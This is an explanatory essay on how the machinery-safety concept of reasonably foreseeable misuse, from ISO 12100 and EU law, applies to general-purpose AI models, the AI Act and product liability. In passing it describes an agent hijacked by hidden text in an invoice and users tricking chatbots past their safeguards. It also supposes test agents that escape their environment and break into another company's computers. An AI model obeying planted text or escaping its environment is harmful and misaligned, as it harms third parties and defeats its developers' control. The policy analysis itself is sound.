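# Reasonably foreseeable misuse: from machinery safety to general-purpose AI models

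## Machinery risk assessment and general-purpose AI models

In product safety, reasonably foreseeable misuse means using a product in a way the designer did not intend but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as climbing on a chair to change a light bulb. A company that sells machines in the European Union must look for such misuse before a machine goes on sale and design against it. Developers of artificial intelligence face the same problem with products that have no fixed purpose. Machinery safety is an obvious place to look for a method because its engineers have documented theirs in detail.

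*Safety of machinery* (2010), which engineers know as ISO 12100, sets out much of machinery risk assessment. It gives the designer of any machine a vocabulary and a procedure. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies.

### The vocabulary of risk

A bench saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a slot in a table. The operator pushes a board across the table and into the blade.

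The ISO standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, such as a severed finger or hearing loss after years of noise. It excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, so a ruined board does not count. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Some hazards are present whenever the machine runs, such as a saw's spinning blade. Others appear without warning, such as kickback, when the blade catches the board and throws it back at the operator.

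A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. A saw running in an empty, locked room presents a hazard, but the hazardous situation begins only when someone's hands come near the blade. ISO also defines a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, such as the hand slipping.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The same saw can therefore carry different risks in a joiner's shop and in a school, even though the worst possible injury is the same. Residual risk is what remains after someone has taken measures against it. ISO counts it at two points, first after the maker has taken measures such as fitting a guard over the blade, and again after the workshop has trained its staff and given them a push stick to keep their fingers away from the teeth. The risk is smaller at the second point but not zero, because the blade has to be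 sharp enough to cut wood and can still injure a hand.

### The five-step loop

ISO is revising the standard. The second draft of the new edition, *Safety of machinery* (2025), sets out the procedure as five steps in a fixed order. The 2010 edition has the same parts.

The designer first determines the limits of the machine. These cover who will use it and for what (including foreseeable misuse), how much space it needs and how long it should last. For the saw, the designer works out, among other things, how thick a board it will take, whether the buyers are joiners or householders, whether children might walk past, and how much room a long board needs behind the blade.

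The next step is to identify hazards and hazardous situations, task by task, over the machine's whole life, from transport and assembly through use to scrapping. Changing the blade, for example, puts a worker's hands in a different place than clearing away offcuts does.

The designer then estimates the risk in each hazardous situation. Quantitative estimates are useful where good data exist, but ISO accepts that many applications allow only qualitative ones. In its draft, ISO advises designers to concentrate on reducing risks rather than on achieving absolute precision. It also warns against presuming that the risk is low because few or no accidents have occurred.

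The step after estimation is evaluation, which means deciding whether the risk needs further reduction. The 2010 edition requires enough risk reduction to meet the law, taking into account the current state of the art, so the required level can change. If saw makers develop a better guard, a design that passed ten years earlier may no longer be good enough.

In the last step, the designer removes the hazard or reduces the risk, trying safe design first, then safeguards, then warnings. The designer then repeats the process, because each measure changes the machine. A new guard may trap fingers or hide the line the operator is trying to cut. The process ends when the risk is low enough. Throughout, the designer considers four things in order of preference: the machine's safety over its whole life, its ability to do its job, its ease of use, and its cost. Removing a bench saw's blade would eliminate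 the cutting hazard, but it isn't an acceptable measure because the saw could no longer do its job.

Engineers use "risk analysis" to mean determining a machine's limits, identifying its hazards and estimating the risks. "Risk assessment" means that analysis plus the evaluation of the risks. Risk reduction is a separate step that comes afterwards.

### Three types of standard and a legal duty

A risk assessment procedure that covers saws, cranes and bread slicers is too general to specify the guard for each machine. ISO addresses this with three types of standards. Type A standards, such as ISO 12100, give basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as safety distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as two-hand controls, across many machines. Type C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines,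 such as bench saws. They take precedence where they differ from a more general standard.

The layers also differ in legal weight. The Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026), a British government list of machinery standards, has one type A entry, ISO 12100, and about a hundred type B entries. A manufacturer who follows only the type A standard does not get a full "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities do not assume on that basis alone that the machine satisfies the law. A type C standard does give this presumption for the requirements it covers, provided the manufacturer applies it on the basis of a risk assessment. According to the notice, machines in a type C category "have a similar intended use and present similar hazards". This similarity, which will be important in the discussion of AI, lets a committee work through the common hazards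 of bench saws once for all manufacturers.

Following a standard is voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to ensure that someone carries out a risk assessment of every product they want to sell. The manufacturer must work out which of the law's essential health and safety requirements apply and what measures they call for. The assessment must cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees at the time of sale, and any behaviour designed to evolve as the machine operates with varying levels of autonomy. Unlike ISO's definition of harm, the law also covers harm to domestic animals, property and, where applicable, the environment.

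Makers can use harmonised standards to show that they have met their legal duty. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A maker can depart from the standard, but then has to show by other means that the machine satisfies the law.

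### Where the standard and the Regulation stand

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still the one in use. A slide deck from April 2026, *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), reports that the first draft of its replacement received a negative vote at CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and that the second failed at both CEN and ISO.

Part of the dispute over the revision of EN ISO 12100 concerns "tolerable risk", which the drafts introduce as a level of risk that people accept in a given context on the basis of society's current values. European trade unions object, in CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, that EU machinery law has no such concept and refers to residual risk. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by a vendor of safety software, French officials think the draft's flowchart would let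 a designer use tolerable risk to get around the risk reduction process that the Regulation prescribes. France also objected that the second draft allowed alternatives to physical guards on moving transmission parts, where the Regulation requires guards. The third draft was changed to meet the objection about guards, but its flowchart is the same.

Certifico's *Informazione tecnica HSE* (2026) reports that ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on that third draft on 20 July 2026, so voting was due to close in mid-October. The German public enquiry ran until 14 September, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026). Publication as an international standard requires approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote. Until a draft is approved, designers work from a text that is sixteen years old.

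The Machinery Regulation has a firmer timetable. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some documents still give 14 January, a miscalculation that the EU corrected within days of publishing the Regulation, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Several groups asked for a delay to the parts on protection against cyberattack, but in April the Commission foresaw no delay, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). It had not yet published its first list of harmonised standards under the Regulation, though reviewers had nearly finished checking about 670 existing standards against the new requirements. IBF Solutions expects the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 to carry over because no successor is ready.

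The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission has to add the requirements to the Regulation through a further legal act, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules concern AI that performs a safety function inside a machine, such as a camera system that stops a saw when it detects a hand near the blade. ISO's drafts deal with the same sort of AI and call for the designer to record limits on its use, such as the type of data used to train it. Such a system performs one function in one machine, so the risk assessment loop can cover it like any other component.

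### Models, systems and thousands of products

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on enormous quantities of text, images or computer code. A computer uses the weights to calculate an output from an input. The same weights can produce a translation, a contract, a working program or advice about a rash, even if the developer didn't specifically plan for any of them. Models at or near the highest capability available are called frontier models.

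Before anyone can use an AI model, somebody has to build it into a system, which means adding at least an interface. Most systems also add standing instructions about how the model should behave, access to documents, filters that block certain requests, or tools that let the model search the web and run programs. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the model is one component of it. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between models and systems and has separate rules for each.

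A developer can make a model available to the public in several ways. It may build its own system and offer it directly. It may sell access over the internet, so that other companies' software can send requests to the model and receive answers. Or it may publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model, retrain it and pass the result on. The company that builds a component into a finished product is the integrator, and one model can have thousands of integrators because the developer can serve another without a new factory or design. A single model may be used in a homework tutor, a tool for summarising medical notes and an agent that pays invoices, and their users may not know that these products share a component.

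General-purpose AI models have a rough parallel in European Union machinery law. "Partly completed machinery" is a product that needs further construction before it can perform its specific application, such as a robot arm without a gripper or a task. Only some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements apply to it, and the manufacturer of the finished machine has to assess how the components interact. Another rule covers changes similar to retraining a published model. Anyone who alters a machine in a way its maker did not foresee, and so creates a danger that requires significant new protective measures, has to carry out a new conformity assessment.

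Comparing a general-purpose model to partly completed machinery helps with the question of who is responsible for what, but the comparison fits badly in one respect. In the Regulation's terms, even partly completed machinery will end up in a specific application with well-defined operations. A robot arm also has a rated load, a reach and a top speed, so its maker can describe how it might crush someone before knowing what the integrator will build. Many of a model's hazards, however, depend on what the integrator connects it to. The same mistake that spoils dinner in a recipe app can send money to a stranger in an invoice agent. Other hazards are present in every product that uses the model. If it can write working malicious software, it can do so in a homework tutor unless something stops it. The developer knows most about what the model can do and little about each use, while the integrator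 knows most about its own use and little about what the model can do.

The five-step loop could still be used for general-purpose AI models. Its steps are not specific to blades and motors, and ISO notes in its 2025 draft that the process can work equally well for risks other than injury to people. Repeating the steps might even be easier for a developer that runs its model on its own computers, because it can change the model after release, while a saw maker cannot change a saw in a customer's workshop. The difficulty is that a designer can reduce only the risks found in the hazard search, and that search starts from the product's limits. For a bench saw, the limits fit on a page or two, and a type C standard has settled much of what follows. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to start from, and the products built on it are not used in similar enough ways to form a type C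 category. It is an open question whether anyone can set limits and list hazards for such a model and, if the list is bound to be incomplete, how much the later steps of estimating, evaluating and reducing risk are worth.

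## What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse

The limits of a machine include its reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the meaning of that phrase determines how far the search for hazards extends and what the manufacturer must do. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must envisage such misuse when they design a machine and write its instructions. They must build the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk and, where appropriate, warn about wrong uses that experience has shown might occur.

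### Unintended, predictable and human

The definition in ISO 12100 depends on what the designer intended and on what counts as "readily predictable human behaviour". In practice, the information supplied with the machine determines what was intended, because ISO equates intended use with use that follows that information. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January, defines misuse relative to the instructions, without referring to the designer's intent.

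Makers can't avoid dealing with a predictable use by excluding it in the manual. If a saw maker who fears claims from people cutting firewood writes "boards only" in the manual, householders will predictably go on cutting firewood. The use then moves from intended use to foreseeable misuse, which the maker still has to deal with.

A manufacturer also can't advertise a use and then avoid responsibility for it by excluding it in the manual. The Regulation forbids sales literature that contradicts the instructions on health and safety. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, counts promotional material and statements among the things that determine intended use. Suppose an AI company's advertisement shows a man asking a chatbot about his blood test. A line in the terms of use saying that the chatbot does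 not give medical advice hardly makes his question misuse.

Whether a use is "readily predictable" depends mainly on experience. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, requires them to consider uses that are predictable from the collective experience of end users. The CEN-CENELEC paper lists past use of the same or similar products, accident information, and knowledge of common human behaviour as evidence to look at. The definition sets no minimum frequency, so standing on the saw table to reach a shelf is predictable even if only one buyer in ten thousand will do it. The designer accounts for that rarity later, when estimating the risk.

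A saw maker can learn how people misuse saws from generations of injuries, but the developer of a model with a new ability has much less evidence to draw on. Some user habits, such as trusting a confident answer or skipping a warning, do carry over from older products.

ISO mostly has in mind ordinary human behaviour, such as reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of concentration, responses to pressure to keep the machine running, and taking the "path of least resistance". ISO/IEC add that the behaviour of all types of users counts, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. They acknowledge that suppliers may feel their customers are not using the product as intended, but tell suppliers to design for known behaviour anyway. Some of this misuse is deliberate, as when an operator takes the guard off a saw because it hides the cutting line.

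The EU's AI Act has its own definition, in Article 3(13). It defines misuse relative to a system's "intended purpose", which the provider specifies and which a general-purpose model barely has. It also refers to "reasonably foreseeable" human behaviour instead of "readily predictable" behaviour. That may be wider, since a company can foresee things that aren't obvious. The largest change is that misuse may also result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, one company's shopping agent may send another company's customer-service chatbot requests that no person wrote or read.

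| Text | What it measures misuse against | Where the misuse comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | The designer's intention | Readily predictable human behaviour |
| Directive 2006/42/EC | The instructions for use | Readily predictable human behaviour |
| ISO/IEC guide | The supplier's intention | Readily predictable behaviour of all types of users |
| CEN-CENELEC paper | The manufacturer's information for use | Lawful and readily predictable human behaviour |
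| AI Act, Article 3(13) | The system's intended purpose | Reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems |

Only the CEN-CENELEC paper makes lawfulness part of the description. That one word makes a large difference for AI.

### From intended use to abuse

CEN and CENELEC approved the paper because industries and regulations were using similar terms in different ways. It is not binding and offers "common understandings" instead of definitions, though its drafters thought it might contribute to a future edition of the ISO/IEC guide. The paper arranges a product's uses on a scale.

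Intended use, at one end of the range, follows the manufacturer's information. For a bench saw, that means cutting boards of the permitted thickness with the guard in place. The next category is other expected use, which the information may not describe but which nobody would call misuse. The paper's example is medical equipment, where "normal use" includes maintenance as well as the medical purpose. Sweeping sawdust off the saw table would be similar.

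Reasonably foreseeable misuse goes against the information for use but happens in good faith. The user may be careless or may break a rule on purpose, but does not mean to do anything unlawful. Pushing a short board past the saw blade by hand when the push stick is hanging on the wall is an example. Loosening the blade to injure the next operator is abuse, the extreme case.

The committee that writes a product standard decides, within the applicable law, whether the standard has to cover foreseeable misuse. The German occupational safety and standards commission KAN argues in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* that machinery standards should cover it as well as intended use. Under *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, however, neither manufacturers nor standards writers need to consider abuse, except in some areas, such as security.

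The paper describes a use as abuse if the manufacturer could not reasonably have anticipated it, or if the user is fully aware that it is unlawful. This description therefore covers both bizarre accidents and crimes that anyone could have predicted. A developer can be certain that somebody will try to use its chatbot for fraud, and under this description the fraud is still abuse because the fraudster knows it is unlawful.

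Six uses of a chatbot show how the scale works outside machinery.

| Use | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A man with chest pain accepts the chatbot's guess that he has indigestion and doesn't call a doctor | Foreseeable misuse | People readily trust a fluent answer, and he acts in good faith |
| A thirteen-year-old confides in a homework tutor | Other expected use, or foreseeable misuse if the terms forbid it | Children predictably do this, and it is lawful |
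| A clerk pastes in customers' records for a summary, unaware that privacy law forbids it | Probably foreseeable misuse | The act is unlawful, but the clerk doesn't know that |
| A bored user pretends to be writing a novel to get an answer the chatbot has refused | Foreseeable misuse | The bypass is deliberate, but the aim is lawful |
| A man asks for help finding his former partner's new address, telling himself he only wants to talk | Unclear | It depends on what he knows and intends |
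| A gang has the chatbot write thousands of messages that pose as a bank's | Abuse | The gang knows that fraud is a crime |

The paper is unclear about whether the clerk's case counts as foreseeable misuse. Its main description requires lawful behaviour, which would rule the clerk out, but its explanatory notes require only that the user has no unlawful intention. The notes' version is more sensible, because designers have more reason to plan for people who don't know the law than for almost anyone else.

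The man looking for his former partner is a harder case because the developer can see his words but not his motives. The gang's request raises the same problem, since a trainer teaching bank staff to recognise fraud might ask for exactly the same message. Saw makers seldom face this problem, because a guard keeps the user's hand away from the blade whatever the user intends. But a chatbot's safeguards often depend on inferring the purpose of a request, and a scale that depends on good faith gives the designer little help with that.

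### Illegal misuse and the exception for cyber threats

The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 makes explicit that a risk assessment does not cover misuse that is illegal or that does not result from readily predictable human behaviour. As an exception, designers must consider cyber threats that could affect safety.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because ISO reasons in the draft that a cybersecurity breach introduces no new hazards but can set off hazardous events. For example, an attacker who takes over a saw's controls can start the blade while someone is changing it, but the designer has already listed the blade as a hazard. The designer therefore adds the attack as another possible cause of an unexpected start, alongside a software error or a power fault.

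The 2010 edition, which is still in use, implicitly takes a similar position on crime. In a 2018 technical report on how the standard relates to computer security, ISO explained that the standard covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO excluded sabotage and spying as criminal acts, and did not regard computer attacks as foreseeable misuse. It still advised manufacturers to consider attacks that could affect safety. The 2025 draft makes this a requirement.

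The preview in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) shows that the third draft, from July 2026, keeps the same definition of foreseeable misuse and still has cyber threats in its scope. It is less certain that the sentence excluding illegal misuse has survived. IBF Solutions does not mention the sentence in its list of the draft's main changes. According to *ISO 12100 Revision*, France threatened another negative vote over two unresolved points. The sentence was not one of them, so it does not seem to have held up the standard.

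Read literally, the exclusion is too broad even for machines. The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety requires workers not to remove safety devices arbitrarily, so an operator who takes off a saw guard to work faster may well be breaking national law. Yet the same ISO draft also requires designers to estimate how likely people are to defeat a safeguard and what incentive they have to do it. ISO presumably means to exclude crimes such as sabotage and not every breach of a safety rule, but the word "illegal" covers both.

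The Machinery Regulation contains a similar exception for attackers. The 2006 directive required control systems to withstand "intended operating stresses and external influences". The Regulation adds "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and to have the machine collect evidence of any intervention in its software. These measures need only be proportionate and protect the safety of the product itself.

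Under this wording, malicious attacks on a machine by third parties can be reasonably foreseeable in EU machinery law. The wording does not cover someone who uses a properly working machine to commit a crime.

The same difference applies to chatbots and agents. If a stranger hides text in an invoice that makes a company's payment agent send him money, he has attacked the product, and something like the cyber exception would cover the attack. The gang that uses a chatbot to write fake bank messages is a paying customer and has not attacked the product, so ISO's exclusion would leave its fraud out of the risk assessment.

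Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards falls somewhere between misuse and a cybersecurity attack. ISO's draft defines cybersecurity as protection of the machine's control system against unauthorised access or attack. The user has authorised access, but the trick looks very much like an attack. ISO's point about hazards still carries over quite well. The model could already write malicious software, and the trick only gets past the measure meant to keep that ability out of reach.

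### Should foreseeable misuse include crime?

The main argument for including crime is that it can be reasonably foreseeable. Fraud with a chatbot is easier to predict than many of the accidents that machine designers plan for. Neither ISO's definition nor Article 3(13) of the AI Act requires the misuse to be lawful, and ISO's exclusion is in a separate clause. A company that applied the AI Act's wording as written would therefore have to count some crimes. Recital 110 of the Act, on the most capable general-purpose models, also refers to international concern about risks from "potential intentional misuse".

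Differences between the products support the same conclusion. A criminal gains little from a bench saw that he couldn't get from a hand saw, and the maker can't know what he does with it. A capable model can give him skills he lacks, such as fluent Japanese or the ability to write malicious software, and can do the same for thousands of other criminals at once. A developer that runs the model on its own computers also handles every request, so it can refuse some and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, it gives up most of that control, so it matters more that it considered criminal use beforehand.

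The opposing view is that crime needs separate methods because criminals adapt. ISO's 2018 report describes machinery safety as a "rather static field" and computer security as a "moving target". Manufacturers carry out most safety measures once, before the first use, while security needs work from several parties over the machine's whole life. For security, ISO suggests that manufacturers ask why someone would attack the machine and what its user has that is valuable, but these questions don't help them anticipate a tired operator's mistakes.

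The future benefit of a safeguard is harder to predict for a chatbot than for a machine. If a better guard halves the injuries from slipping hands, the designer can expect roughly the same benefit next year, because people whose hands slip aren't trying to get past the guard. Fraudsters study a chatbot's filters, so a filter that stops most of them in March may stop few in June. The difference is one of degree, since machine operators also find ways round guards that annoy them. But an operator usually wants to finish a job, and stops looking for a way round once the guard no longer gets in the way.

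There is also a practical objection. Machinery law requires makers to eliminate a hazard if they can before turning to safeguards. A developer that applied this rule to every criminal use would have to remove abilities that honest people need, such as writing the fraud trainer's fake bank message. A developer could argue that a model has to be able to write persuasive letters, just as a saw has to keep its blade. It is harder to judge how much usefulness to give up to prevent a given amount of crime, because the people who benefit from an ability are often not the people harmed by its misuse.

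Disconnection isn't much help for a chatbot either, because it has to accept text from strangers to work. ISO considers a machine with no direct or indirect link to outside computer systems safe from computer attack, and tells manufacturers to ask whether a machine needs a connection at all.

The arguments for using separate methods to estimate and reduce the risk of crime are convincing, but they are a much weaker reason to leave crime out of the search for hazards, since nobody can choose a method for a threat they haven't identified. ISO's own report does not support leaving it out. Under the report, the manufacturer finishes the safety assessment and then examines the resulting design for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The security measures follow the usual order, from removing the weakness by design to informing users about what remains.

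Dividing the work also creates a risk that each team will assume the other has dealt with a problem. ISO anticipates this between companies: "No party can assign to another the responsibility for IT-security". The same should hold between a developer's safety and security teams, particularly in cases like the man looking for his former partner, where nobody knows at the start which team should handle it.

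### Liability for foreseeable misuse

Product liability law deals with misuse after someone has suffered harm. In the United States, foreseeable misuse by the customer usually does not, on its own, excuse a company from liability for a defective product. The California Supreme Court applied this idea to a machine in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), after a construction loader injured its operator. Under one of the court's two tests, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.

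Misuse can still be a defence. Under California's model jury instructions, the company has to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. This test is close to the first half of CEN-CENELEC's description of abuse, but it does not require the second half, that the user knew they were breaking the law.

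OpenAI has raised misuse as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the harm at least in part to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It cited terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also denied causing his death and stated that ChatGPT had directed him more than a hundred times to seek help.

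The terms may show that a use was unauthorised, but they are poor evidence that it was unforeseeable, because a company that prohibits something by name has usually thought of it. When a teenager in distress confides in a chatbot and gets round its refusals, that is clearly foreseeable misuse by the standards of machinery safety. Foreseeability alone would not win the parents their lawsuit, because they would still have to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect contributed to Adam's death.

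An AI product could also cause harm without any human misusing it. Suppose a developer tests how well its agents can hack, and the agents leave the test environment and break into another company's computers. ISO's definition of misuse would not cover this, because it refers to human behaviour. The AI Act's reference to interaction with other systems comes closer, but here the developer's own agents go wrong without anyone else's system misusing them.

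EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The examples given, a machine user who loses concentration and the behaviour of children, come from machine safety. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice telling the man with chest pain to consult a doctor would not by itself decide his claim.

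Under the directive, a manufacturer is just as liable to the injured person when an attacker exploits a weakness that makes the product defective. The maker of a payment agent could therefore be liable for harm caused by the stranger with the doctored invoice, if the agent was defective and the directive covers the victim's kind of loss. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely economic loss, such as money lost to fraud, so someone who sends their savings to the gang posing as a bank would have to rely on other law.

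## Setting the limits of use

Setting a machine's limits is the first step of an ISO 12100 risk assessment. Besides limits of use, space and time, ISO lists a few others in its 2025 draft, such as the materials the machine can process and whether it can work outdoors.

### People, space and time

The use limits include intended use, foreseeable misuse, and whatever users have to do when the machine goes wrong. For example, offcuts wedge in bench saws, and somebody will reach in to free them.

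Most of the use limits concern people. The designer considers whether the users will be professionals or householders, and how much training operators, maintenance staff, apprentices and the general public are likely to have. The designer also considers users' age, sex, strength, eyesight, hearing and dominant hand. A switch that suits a right-handed joiner may make a left-handed one reach across the blade. If the maker has no specific information about its buyers, ISO recommends using general population data, such as tables of body measurements.

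The limits also cover people who never touch the machine, and ISO groups them by what they are likely to know. Someone operating a nearby machine probably understands the hazards of a saw. An office worker may not, but knows which walkways to use. A visitor or a child may not know the hazards or the walkways.

Space limits cover how far the machine's parts move, how much room people need to run and repair it, and where the controls and power connection are. Time limits cover the expected life of the machine and its parts, and how often they need servicing. ISO also asks designers to consider misuse when setting time limits. For example, a householder who forces wet logs through a saw will wear out its bearings sooner than a joiner will.

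If a saw maker forgets that schools buy saws, the search for hazards will leave out pupils crowding round the table, the risk estimates will be based on trained users, and the warnings will use words that only a joiner knows. The later steps won't correct the mistake, because each one starts from the results of the one before. The maker can go back and add schools, but may not think of it until a pupil gets hurt.

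The same headings fit some AI products quite well. For software, "space" can mean what the product has access to, such as files, accounts and other programs. A company that builds a homework tutor on someone else's model can then fill in every row of the table below, while the model's developer can fill in very little of it.

| Limit | Bench saw | Homework tutor | The model inside the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
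| Tasks | Cutting boards up to a stated thickness | Explaining school mathematics | Anything people can put into words, pictures or code |
| Users | Joiners and householders | Pupils aged 11 to 16 and their teachers | Anyone with access |
| Other people exposed | Workers nearby, visitors, children | Classmates whom pupils write about | Anyone the output reaches |
| Space | The table and the room around it | A chat window with no access to the web or email | Whatever integrators connect |
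| Time | Ten years, with regular blade changes | One school year, then a review | Until the developer withdraws it, or indefinitely if the weights are public |

### Robot arms and work cells

Like general-purpose AI models, some machines have no single use. An industrial robot arm can weld car doors, stack boxes or polish taps, and its maker often doesn't know which it will do. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, deals with this in two parts. Part 1 is for the arm's maker, and Part 2 is for the integrator, who builds a work cell by adding a gripper or a welding torch, a program, conveyors and fences. The maker has to assess the risks of the arm without a set task, while the integrator has to assess the risks of the particular cell.

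The limits get narrower from the first assessment to the second, most clearly the limits on space. The "maximum space" is everything the arm, its tool and the workpiece could sweep through. The integrator can fit mechanical stops or other limiting devices that confine the arm to a smaller "restricted space". The "operating space" is the still smaller part that the robot uses when it runs its program.

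The maker also has to tell the integrator how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. An integrator might put a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone breaks one, across the front of the cell. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so if the cell takes half a second to stop, the person covers 80 centimetres. The curtain has to stand at least that far from the danger. Without the maker's figures, the integrator would have to test the arm or guess.

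A robot arm without a tool or a task normally counts as partly completed machinery under the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Its maker can't declare that it satisfies the law as a finished machine, because nobody has decided what the machine will be. Instead, the maker assesses the risks it can, prepares technical documentation and signs a "declaration of incorporation", which lists the legal requirements it has met. It also writes assembly instructions with the conditions for building the arm into a machine safely. The technical documentation must include detailed plans of subassemblies only where someone would need them to check that the arm meets the safety requirements.

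The Regulation treats a machine as complete, rather than partly completed, if it lacks only the software for an application that its maker foresaw and assessed. A packaging machine that still needs its packaging program is therefore legally complete, whereas a robot arm that could weld or stack boxes is not.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also starts from what a product is for. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, this concept comes from EU product safety law.

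*General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) notes that, under the original proposal, a system's intended purpose influences whether it counts as high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but a chatbot that could rank them on request generally does not until someone gives it that purpose.

Article 9 bases the risk assessment on the intended purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks that arise when people use it for that purpose, then estimate and evaluate the risks of both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Read literally, Article 9 introduces misuse one step later than ISO 12100, which includes it in the limits from the start. In practice, though, a provider can hardly estimate the risk of a misuse it hasn't identified.

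General-purpose models have a separate chapter. Article 53 requires their developers to document each model for companies that want to build it into their own systems, although developers of freely licensed open models are mostly exempt. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes this documentation as covering the model's intended tasks, the types of system it suits, its usage policies and technical details such as input and output formats. It should help these companies understand what the model can and can't do.

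Under Article 25, a bank that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

This resembles the arrangement for robots, in that the developer describes the component, and the integrator gives it a purpose and is responsible for the finished product. But the maker of a robot arm also has to assess the arm's risks, while the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document it.

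The Act requires a risk assessment only from developers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An EU Code of Practice sets out how developers can do the assessment. Kutterer points out that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use, so these developers have to start from kinds of harm, such as a major accident or a disrupted election, rather than from an intended purpose.

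Kutterer also thinks the definitions are circular, because a systemic risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and the law doesn't settle which risks those are. Most of the risks OpenAI listed with GPT-4 in 2023 had already appeared in smaller models. On a strict reading, a developer could leave out a serious risk because weaker models share it, whereas a saw maker has to assess the danger from the blade even though older saws had blades too.

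The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

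One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. Because of the delay, a company that ranks job applicants with a general-purpose model won't have to carry out its own Article 9 assessment for another year, although it can already get documentation from the developer.

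### How the Act came to have two regimes

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed nearly all the duties on providers of finished systems. Their model suppliers were only expected to cooperate. According to Kutterer, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, each trained for one task such as sorting images. A provider could buy such a model for a known purpose and ask the supplier for the information it needed.

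In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose, according to the text in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). They would have stayed outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. The reasoning was consistent with product safety law, but the proposal would have left the companies that knew most about these systems with almost no obligations under the Act.

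*General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) sets out the case against this. Businesses using the systems would have had to meet the high-risk requirements themselves, which might have been too difficult for small companies, or even impossible. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, objected that these businesses would be fully responsible for any damage even if the developer helped them with the technicalities.

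After France took over the chair in 2022, its version did the opposite, extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. The member states kept this approach in the position they adopted that December, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the details to a later law. Kutterer notes that a developer could have avoided the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its usage policy.

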